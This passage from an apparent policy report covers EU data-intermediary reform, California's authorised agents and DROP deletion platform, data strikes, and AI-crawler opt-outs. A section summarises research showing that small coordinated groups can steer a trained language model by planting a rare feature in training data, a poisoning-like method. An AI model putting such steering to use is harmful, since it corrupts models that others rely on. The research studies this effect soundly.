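The Commission's proposal would repeal the Data Governance Act and move a shorter version of its rules into the Data Act, the EU's general law on access to data. Intermediaries would no longer have to register, but only those that did could call themselves recognised in the EU and use the logo, as Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* explains. The proposal would also remove the requirement for a separate legal entity. For data altruism, it would drop the legal requirement for a rulebook and countries' duty to set up national arrangements.

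The Commission expects these changes to save intermediaries up to €6 million a year and bring 21 to 36 new ones into the market. It based both estimates on 150 intermediaries, but only 27 exist. At the €40,000 a year it assumes each would save, 27 intermediaries would save €1.08 million. It also assumes that lower costs would increase the number of intermediaries by 14% to 24%, which would add about four to six to the existing 27.

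The staff paper acknowledges that a voluntary scheme could reduce oversight, transparency and users' trust, but considers the danger limited while the market is so small. That is true now, but the danger would grow if the reform worked and the market expanded. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* warns that the trust label could become nominal without mandatory registration, which was meant to back it with enforceable duties. An intermediary could also be part of the same legal entity as a business that wants the data, which would make a conflict of interest harder for outsiders to notice.

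A voluntary label can still work if customers look for it, as many do with organic food. But shoppers buy food every week, while hardly anyone has ever chosen a data intermediary, so the label would have to build a reputation from scratch.

Parliament may want stricter rules than the Commission. An opinion by the European Parliament's legal affairs committee (2026) would strengthen intermediaries' duties on transparency, security and secondary uses of data to preserve their neutrality. The joint draft report of the two leading committees also contains new rules on data intermediation, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In the Council of the EU, the presidency turned down several amendments because it thought reopening the substance of the Data Governance Act went beyond simplification. None of the three versions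 is known to require controllers to deal with the representative people have chosen, which is the change a data trust would need most.

### Agents in California

California already imposes such a duty. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, people can appoint an *authorised agent*, a person or a company, to ask businesses to give access to, correct, delete or stop selling their data. The agent needs signed permission and may not use the person's data for its own purposes. Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, runs an app called Permission Slip that sends such requests for its users.

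A weakness of this right is that, for access, correction and deletion requests, a business may ask the person to verify their identity or confirm that they appointed the agent. This sensibly protects against fraud, since a stranger could otherwise obtain someone's file with a forged signature, but it also gives the person back much of the work that the agent was supposed to take over. If an agent sends requests for 30,000 members and 40% of them overlook the company's email, 12,000 requests fail even though those members still want them fulfilled.

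Evidence on how companies treat agents comes mainly from enforcement, so it shows some of what goes wrong but not how often. In March 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency fined Honda $632,500, partly for making people confirm directly that they had authorised an agent to opt out of data sales for them. The rules do not allow this check for opt-outs, where an impostor could do little harm. People who act for themselves face similar obstacles. An Iowa data broker settled with the agency over claims that it had demanded unnecessary information from people who wanted to opt out (Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker*).

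A web browser can do part of an agent's job by automatically telling each site that the user refuses the sale of their data. CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) announces a penalty over claims that Hertz failed to process these signals and made opting out needlessly difficult. Hertz must now test its opt-outs every quarter. The agency also ordered the clothing retailer Filson to stop selling device data to advertising companies or sharing it with them until it can certify that it complies. California will require browsers to offer the signal from January 2027, which should greatly increase the number of people who send it.

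### One request to every data broker

Few people used their right to contact data brokers one by one. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* found that nearly 150 of about 570 registered brokers received no deletion requests from Californians in their latest reporting period. This is unsurprising because most people can't name one data broker, and writing to 650 of them at ten minutes each would take 108 hours.

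California's Delete Act, passed in 2023, replaces those letters with one form. The Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, or DROP, opened to the public on 1 January 2026, and brokers have had to process its requests since 1 August.

If Ines moved to Sacramento, she would first prove that she lived in California through a separate state system, which shares only the result with DROP. She would then enter details such as her name, email address and phone number, and could add her phone's advertising ID or her car's identification number. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), the whole process takes less than ten minutes.

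DROP immediately turns these entries into *hashes*, scrambled codes that are always the same for the same input. At least every 45 days, each broker downloads the codes, hashes its own records the same way and looks for matches. A broker that already has Ines's email address can then recognise her, and DROP doesn't have to send the address to hundreds of brokers that may not have it. In principle, a broker could recover phone numbers by hashing every possible number and comparing the results, so the method protects people better against leaks than against dishonest brokers.

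A broker that matches a deletion request to its records must delete all the information it has about the requester, unless an exemption applies, and report the result. This can take up to 90 days. The broker must also delete anything it later collects about the requester, who does not need to ask again. Brokers therefore keep a list of people whose data they must exclude, according to JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live*.

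| Status shown to the person | What it means | What the broker may still have |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | The broker found the person and deleted their data | Any exempt data |
| Exempt | The broker found the person, but the law lets it keep the data | The exempt data |
| Opted out | The details matched several people | Everything, but it may no longer sell or share the data |
| Not found | The broker has no data on the person, or the details did not match | Possibly data filed under an old address or phone number |
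| Pending | The broker has not processed the request | Everything |

The Delete Act has large exemptions. Brokers can keep information from public records, such as property registers. The Act also does not apply to businesses to the extent that federal law on credit reports covers them, so Californians can't use DROP to remove themselves from a credit agency's files. Most importantly, it does not cover data that people gave a company directly, because California defines a data broker as a business that sells information about people with whom it has no direct relationship. Meta can therefore keep what its users post, and a supermarket can keep its loyalty card records.

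### What DROP has achieved so far

More people signed up than the agency had forecast. PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks* (2026) reports over 18,000 requests in the first two days. The total passed 300,000 at the start of June (CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026)) and 325,000 by 10 July. On 25 August, MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026) reported more than half a million. Weekly sign-ups had risen from about 4,000 in spring to more than 25,000 around when deletions began. News coverage probably explains some of this increase, but people may also be more willing to fill in a form once it has an effect.

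CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reports that more than 550,000 people had joined by the beginning of October. That is about 1.4% of California's population. Of these users, 99% had their data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by at least 100. The agency describes these as results for the first three months of processing, although only about nine weeks had passed since 1 August. The 70% figure is much more impressive, because hardly anyone could have obtained 100 deletions by writing letters.

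The brokers report these results themselves. Each broker must undergo an independent audit every three years, starting in 2028, according to the presentation *DROP Update*. Until then, CalPrivacy has to find false reports by other means, and it has said it will review how brokers handled the first 90 days (Manatt's *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026)).

A broker owes $200 per request for each day that it fails to delete data as required, so one that ignored 550,000 valid requests could owe $110 million a day. Failing to register, or giving false information in the register, also costs $200 a day. Actual fines have been far smaller. In August 2026 the agency concluded a case against SalesIntel, a Virginia company that advertises more than 200 million professional contacts (CalPrivacy's *SalesIntel Research Inc Decision and Final Stipulated Order* (2026)).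 Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports that a Virginia broker, apparently the same one, agreed to honour requests made through DROP and to pay $36,400 for registering late, which equals 182 days of penalties at $200 a day.

A fine of this size can't hurt a large broker much, but it makes staying off the register year after year expensive. The platform depends on registration, because a broker the state doesn't know about never downloads the requests. The number of registered brokers rose from about 575 in February to more than 650 in October. By November CalPrivacy had brought 17 enforcement actions against brokers.

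Data externalities undermine DROP less than they undermine most individual refusals. Other people's data may reveal what a nurse of Ines's age is likely to buy, but it is a poor guide to her mobile number or new address. Such details make up much of what brokers sell, and deletion removes hers even if nobody else signs up.

### How the three approaches compare

| | British trust pilots | EU intermediaries | California |
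|---|---|---|---|
| Can people delegate their rights? | No express right to have trustees make requests | Intermediaries may help people use their rights, but controllers have no new duty to deal with them | Yes, to an agent; for deletion by brokers, also through DROP |
| Who pays? | A charitable foundation | The intermediary's customers | Brokers pay fees for DROP; agents find their own income |
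| Is the intermediary loyal? | Trustees would owe undivided loyalty | Neutral between the parties, with a duty to act in individuals' best interests when helping them use their rights | Agents may use the data only for the request; DROP carries out a fixed instruction |
| How many joined? | No published membership | 27 intermediaries by November 2025; number of users unknown | More than 550,000 people on DROP by October 2026 |
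| Did a controller change its conduct? | No known case | No known case of one acting for individuals | Yes, brokers report deleting data on a large scale |

California's numbers are better mainly because its law requires brokers to open an account, pay, download the requests and act on them. An EU cooperative has to persuade a controller to talk to it, and a trust would first have to persuade the controller that it had the authority to speak for data subjects.

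DROP also avoids the problem of loyalty by giving the intermediary no choices to make. A website that only passes on the instruction "delete" needs good security and a budget, but not the judgement, supervision and insurance required for trustees who decide which research deserves members' data. However, this simplicity means that people cannot use DROP to negotiate. A Californian who would gladly share their shopping records with cancer researchers, but not with advertisers, cannot say so in the form. The legislature set the same terms for everyone, and Delacroix and Lawrence wanted trusts to correct that uniformity.

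Their proposal and California's platform could work together. If people in the EU could appoint a representative whose requests controllers had to accept, a public platform could handle simple deletions for millions of people, and trusts could negotiate for the smaller number who wanted particular terms. Agents in California already have much of the legal authority a trust would need, but they mostly use it to send individual requests in bulk, and it is unclear whether any has tried to bargain collectively. Trusts may therefore need a right to delegate, but that right may not be enough to create them.

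### Do any of them reach AI training data?

California comes closest. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) explains that brokers must state in the public register whether they sold personal data to, or shared it with, developers of generative AI in the past year. Once a broker deletes someone's record in response to a DROP request, it cannot later sell that record to a developer. The request does not apply to developers that have already bought the data, and it does not change models already trained on it.

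A developer that scrapes the web itself is harder to reach. If it doesn't sell the data, it is probably not a data broker and so would not receive requests from DROP. An authorised agent could write to it directly, but California's general right to deletion covers only data that a business collected from the person, and scraped data usually come from somebody else's website. The law also excludes much information that people have made public themselves. All three limits would probably apply to Ines's forum post about her back operation. California is still ahead of the European debate on another point, because its law has expressly stated since 2025 that an AI system capable of outputting personal information can contain it.

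None of the British pilots is known to have dealt with a company that trained AI on members' posts, although a trust for doctors' records could one day set terms for medical AI. In the EU, an intermediary could license its members' data for training, and the Commission hopes that more data sharing will help European developers. But an intermediary only handles data that people choose to share through it. A developer has little reason to buy a licence from a cooperative if it can take public posts on the basis of legitimate interests, which a new clause in the GDPR may soon confirm.

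## Experiments on withholding and changing data as a group

A developer will pay a cooperative for a licence, or bargain with a data trust, only if losing the members' data would make its product worse. Researchers have simulated groups of users who delete their data, or change it in a coordinated way, to measure how much a model's performance drops. Website owners have tried withholding data in practice by blocking the crawlers that collect text for AI.

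### Data strikes against a film recommender

Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, simulated people who delete their ratings from a film recommendation service but keep using it. They used two versions of the public research dataset MovieLens, one with 1 million ratings by 6,040 people and the other with 20 million ratings. A recommender uses everybody's ratings to predict which films a person will enjoy. If it has no ratings from that person, it can only list the films with the highest average scores.

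The researchers measured what share of the films people liked appeared at the top of their lists. With all the data in the small version, the share was 77.4%. When a random 30% of users went on strike, it fell to 76.7%. An unpersonalised list of the best-rated films reaches about 76%, so the strike removed about half of the gain from personalisation. A strike by 37.5% of users reduced the system's accuracy to that of an algorithm from 1999.

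Half of a small margin can be worth a lot of money. Vincent and colleagues cite Netflix, where personalised recommendations account for about $1 billion in revenue. A boycott did far more damage. If the same 30% of users left the service altogether, the share of successful recommendations dropped to 53.9%, because the company could no longer recommend films to them. People whose posts a developer has scraped may never have been its customers, in which case they cannot boycott it and can only withhold their data, which is the weaker threat.

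The strike was also less effective in the larger dataset. A 30% strike removed 37% of the benefit of personalisation there, compared with 50% in the small dataset, and most of that loss fell on the strikers. Users who had not joined lost only 4.2% of the benefit, compared with 25.4% in the small dataset. For them to lose as much in the large dataset, 77% of users would have had to strike. A bigger dataset contains more people with similar tastes, whose ratings make up for the missing ones, and this same data externality is why one person's refusal has so little effect.

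Vincent and colleagues consider a 30% strike realistic because surveys found that 28% to 35% of consumers in Europe and the United States had bought or avoided products for political reasons. This seems optimistic, because the surveys counted such acts against any company, whereas a strike needs people to act against the same company at the same time.

Strikes by groups with unusual tastes had a more concentrated effect. When half of the users under 18 went on strike, recommendations for the other under-18s got worse by 0.27%, compared with 0.03% for everyone else. A strike by horror fans had a similar pattern. These effects are small, but they suggest that a specialised group can damage one part of a service without recruiting millions of people, although the users it hurts most are those most like its own members.

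### Changing data instead of withholding them

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies groups that keep supplying data but alter it in an agreed way. Suppose a platform for freelancers uses a model to tag résumés with skills. If members of a group add the same harmless feature to their résumés, and the platform trains its model on those résumés, the model may learn to associate the feature with a well-paid skill.

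The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) states their main result in its simplest form, for a model that always predicts the most likely label:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ

Here α is the group's share of the training data, and ξ is the share of ordinary data that already has the feature. The group's success, S(α), is the probability that the trained model gives the answer the group wants when given a randomly chosen person's data with the feature added.

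Suppose there are 100,000 résumés, of which 1,000 come from the group, so α is 0.01. One in 1,000 of the other résumés also has the feature, so ξ is 0.001. The feature then appears in all 1,000 of the group's résumés and in 99 of the other 99,000. Even if all 99 point to a different skill, the group's résumés far outnumber them. The formula gives 1 − 99 × 0.001, so the group succeeds at least 90.1% of the time.

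| Group's share of the data | Guaranteed success if 1 in 1,000 other résumés has the feature | Guaranteed success if 1 in 100 has it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | None |
| 1% | 90.1% | 1% |
| 10% | 99.1% | 91% |

These are minimums, and a group may do better. They show why a small group can achieve more by changing its data than by withholding them. Other people's data easily replace what the group withholds, but hardly any of them contradict a rare feature.

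Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 real résumés from a freelancing platform, training a small language model more than 2,000 times. Groups that could change both the text and the skill labels reliably steered the model with less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. On many platforms, though, clients or staff choose the labels. Groups that could change only the text needed about 1% to 5% of the data, depending on how common the skill was, and even then they could get the skill onto the model's list but not reliably to the top.

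A group can steer a model's output without the developer's agreement, which bargaining would require, and freelancers outside the group may benefit too. Suppose full success is worth €100 to each member, outsiders who do nothing get 60% of the benefit, and joining costs €20. At a success rate S, a member gains 100S − 20 and an outsider gains 60S, so joining is the better choice for everyone once S exceeds 50%. Below that rate, somebody has to cover the early members' costs, as a charity or a public fund could do for a trust.

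A group's success may also harm other people. The thesis *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) studies fans who coordinate changes to their playlists to promote a musician. If the musician is already becoming popular, the fans can even improve the recommender by helping it detect the trend sooner. But when a group moves its members up a list of job applicants, other applicants move down. Distorting data would also be a poor tactic for a data trust, because a trust that offers hospitals reliable records can hardly threaten to make them unreliable.

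### Several groups and a developer that reacts

Delacroix and Lawrence want many trusts with different aims, but recent experiments suggest that these trusts could interfere with each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with two groups, neither of which was trying to stop the other. In some cases, each group succeeded almost every time when it acted alone, but only about a quarter of the time when both acted at once.

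Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, worked out how groups that change training data at the same time affect each other's success. Suppose four groups each supply 10% of the training data. If they all want the model to give the same answer for the same feature, they count as one group with 40%. If their aims are unrelated, each has only the strength of its own 10%. If they want different answers for the same feature, they cancel each other out. In simulations where four groups of similar size together held 40% of the data, the average guaranteed success was 97% when they shared an aim and close to zero when they were in full conflict.

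In their earlier paper, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025), Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues imagine neighbourhood associations that want a city's software to recommend different protections against heat and flooding. Each association may have good evidence for its own street, but they still need a coordinator, which could be a trust or a federation of trusts.

The 2026 paper also shows that removing a connection from a model is harder than adding one. A new feature is easy to add because it is rare, while an existing connection is supported throughout everyone else's data. If Ines, the nurse in Ghent, and her colleagues wanted hospital software to stop associating back operations with sick leave, their changes would have to counteract every other post and record that suggests the connection. Data subjects will often want to remove an inference about themselves,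 so adding a connection may be less useful to them even though it is easier.

Developers can also make their models harder to influence, sometimes for good reasons. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) examines *differential privacy*, a method that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. During training, the developer caps how far each example can move the model and adds random noise. The cap and the noise also weaken a group's signal. The paper shows, in theory and in experiments, that stronger privacy makes it harder for a group of a given size to succeed. A law that required differential privacy would therefore make Ines's post safer from extraction but give her and her colleagues less influence over the model. The noise also makes the model less accurate, which is a disadvantage for the developer.

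Platforms with many users may be more vulnerable to collective action, according to *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025), because a group with more members can better estimate which changes will work. The theory has worked most clearly with small models that classify people's own records. Developers of large language models draw on trillions of words from many sources and choose which to keep, so a result from 25,000 résumés may not apply to such models.

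### Websites that close themselves to AI crawlers

A website can publish a file called robots.txt that lists the crawlers it does not want. In the EU, this file can have legal force. Copyright law allows anyone to mine lawfully accessible text unless the rightholder has reserved this use in machine-readable form, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect these reservations. Ines depends on her forum's operator to write the file.

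Popular sites are far more likely than ordinary ones to restrict crawlers. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, summarises other researchers' counts. In 2024, 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to three training datasets had restrictive rules, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. By the end of 2023, 48% of leading news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers.

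In October 2026 Lawenda checked 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. The site lists came from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, so they left out sites that block its crawler. A random sample of Slovak domains, which included such sites, gave a slightly higher share, 4.30%.

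Most Czech and Slovak site owners who opted out had the setting switched on for them by their web-shop platform or hosting company, which accounts for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones. When the setting was on by default, it covered 60% to 95% of a provider's sites, but when owners had to switch it on themselves, at most 2.1% did. Defaults had a similar effect on individual opt-outs from Meta's training. Anyone organising a withdrawal may achieve more by persuading one platform than by recruiting thousands of members, though the platform's choice is weak evidence of what its customers want.

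Many of these withdrawals have gaps. Between 20% and 42% of sites that block crawlers by name block only those of a single operator. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) reports that crawlers do not obey every instruction. A new robots.txt file also has no effect on text already collected, unless the developer chooses to apply it to old data. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open language model whose developers did this, removing text they had already collected from sites that now block popular AI crawlers.

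### How much a model loses

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how such withdrawals affect a developer's model. From a large collection of educational web text, they removed everything from sites that blocked any of a list of AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the text by 8%. They then trained one model on the full collection and another on the permitted part, using the same amount of text for each.

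| Training text | Average score on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5% |
| Permitted text only | 42.8% |
| Permitted text without 1,158 news publishers | 42.6% |

The differences are too small to be meaningful. Even removing all those news publishers had almost no effect, partly because other sites republish their articles. Before the filtering, 0.354% of the documents in the collection shared a long passage with a New York Times page. Afterwards, 0.267% did, so about three quarters of the overlap remained despite the newspaper's withdrawal.

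Withholding text did make a difference in medicine. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion words and word parts of permitted text and trained it further, with or without text from medical sites that had opted out. Including the medical text raised its score from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions about biomedical research, and from 44.5% to 46.9% on public health and science. A model with much less training showed no consistent gain. The sites belonged to major publishers, so this is evidence about specialist text and only indirectly about patients' own data.

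The models trained on permitted text were also worse at recognising false claims designed to mislead them, possibly because reliable sources opt out more often. Lawenda cites a 2026 count in which 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A successful withdrawal of data can make a model worse for the public without doing the developer much harm.

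Fan and colleagues used models with 1.5 billion parameters and leave open whether the results hold for the leading commercial models, which are far larger. Larger models memorise more of their training text, so they might lose more when some of it is missing. They also did not test social media posts or how well a model writes Flemish slang, so their results do not refute Meta's argument that it needed European users' posts to train models that reflect those users' languages and cultures.

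These results weaken a group's bargaining position, but they might help it in court. If a model does just as well without certain posts, a developer that relies on legitimate interests can hardly claim that those posts are necessary. Fan and colleagues made the kind of comparison that the Cologne court never required of Meta, and a supervisory authority could ask a developer to do the same with the data in dispute. It would then be awkward for the developer to argue in court that it needs people's posts after calling them worthless in negotiations.

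### When a group has leverage

A developer has no reason to pay more for permission to use data than it would lose without that permission. That loss depends mainly on whether the developer can get equivalent data elsewhere.

| What the group can withhold | What the developer can do instead | Likely leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on common subjects | Use other people's posts, or copies | Very little |
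| Data in a model it has already trained | Keep using the model | None, unless the law makes it retrain or delete the model |
| Text that a computer can imitate | Generate synthetic data | Little, and less as the imitation improves |
| Specialist records that few people can supply | Look for the remaining few | Considerable, if the group holds most of them |
| New data that a product needs continually | Manage for a while with old data | Grows as the old data go out of date |

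The second row depends on regulation. *Data Leverage* (2020) argues that the power of a data strike depends on how well the law can force companies to retrain their models regularly or delete them. Without such a rule, strikers have to wait until the company decides to train a new model, and unlearning removes too little to be a substitute.

Synthetic data can replace examples of how people write more easily than they can replace facts about what has happened to them. A model can generate a thousand plausible complaints about night shifts, but it cannot supply the actual number of nurses who were off sick in Ghent last week. If synthetic data are less suitable for training an assistant, as Meta told the Cologne court, real posts have some collective value, though any one group's posts are still easy to replace.

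American film and television writers made generative AI a central issue in their 2023 strike and won protection for their authorship and their work. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), however, the agreement left open whether studios may train models on the writers' work. The writers could withhold future scripts, but not those the studios already had. They were also withholding labour, which hurt the studios much more directly than a loss of training data would have.

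The share of the relevant data that a data trust controls therefore matters more than the number of its members. Withholding the posts of 30,000 care workers would make little difference to a company with 400 million European users, because they are only 0.0075% of those users. But if 400 people in Europe have a rare disease and 300 of them join a trust, the other 100 may be too few to train and test a diagnostic model. Where data are more plentiful, a trust may need most of the people concerned to join, as the 77% figure from the large film dataset suggests.

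The groups with the most leverage may also have the most to lose by using it. Patients with a rare disease want researchers to find a treatment, so trustees who owe them loyalty could hardly withhold their data from everyone. The trustees could more credibly refuse one company and supply its rival. *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?* (Vincent and Hecht, 2021) studies this kind of pressure. The right to portability would help trustees apply it, at least where the company holds the data under consent or a contract. The position paper *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) calls for technical tools for bargaining and legal support for the organisations that bargain.

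Ines's trust of care workers would probably do better to bargain over shift records than over forum posts. A company that makes staffing software needs recent records from real wards, and nurses create new ones every night. But the hospital is the data controller for those records, and although an access request gives Ines a copy, it doesn't stop the hospital from supplying the company. The trust would first need an agreement with the hospital, and the nurses' strongest bargaining power in that negotiation might be their labour.
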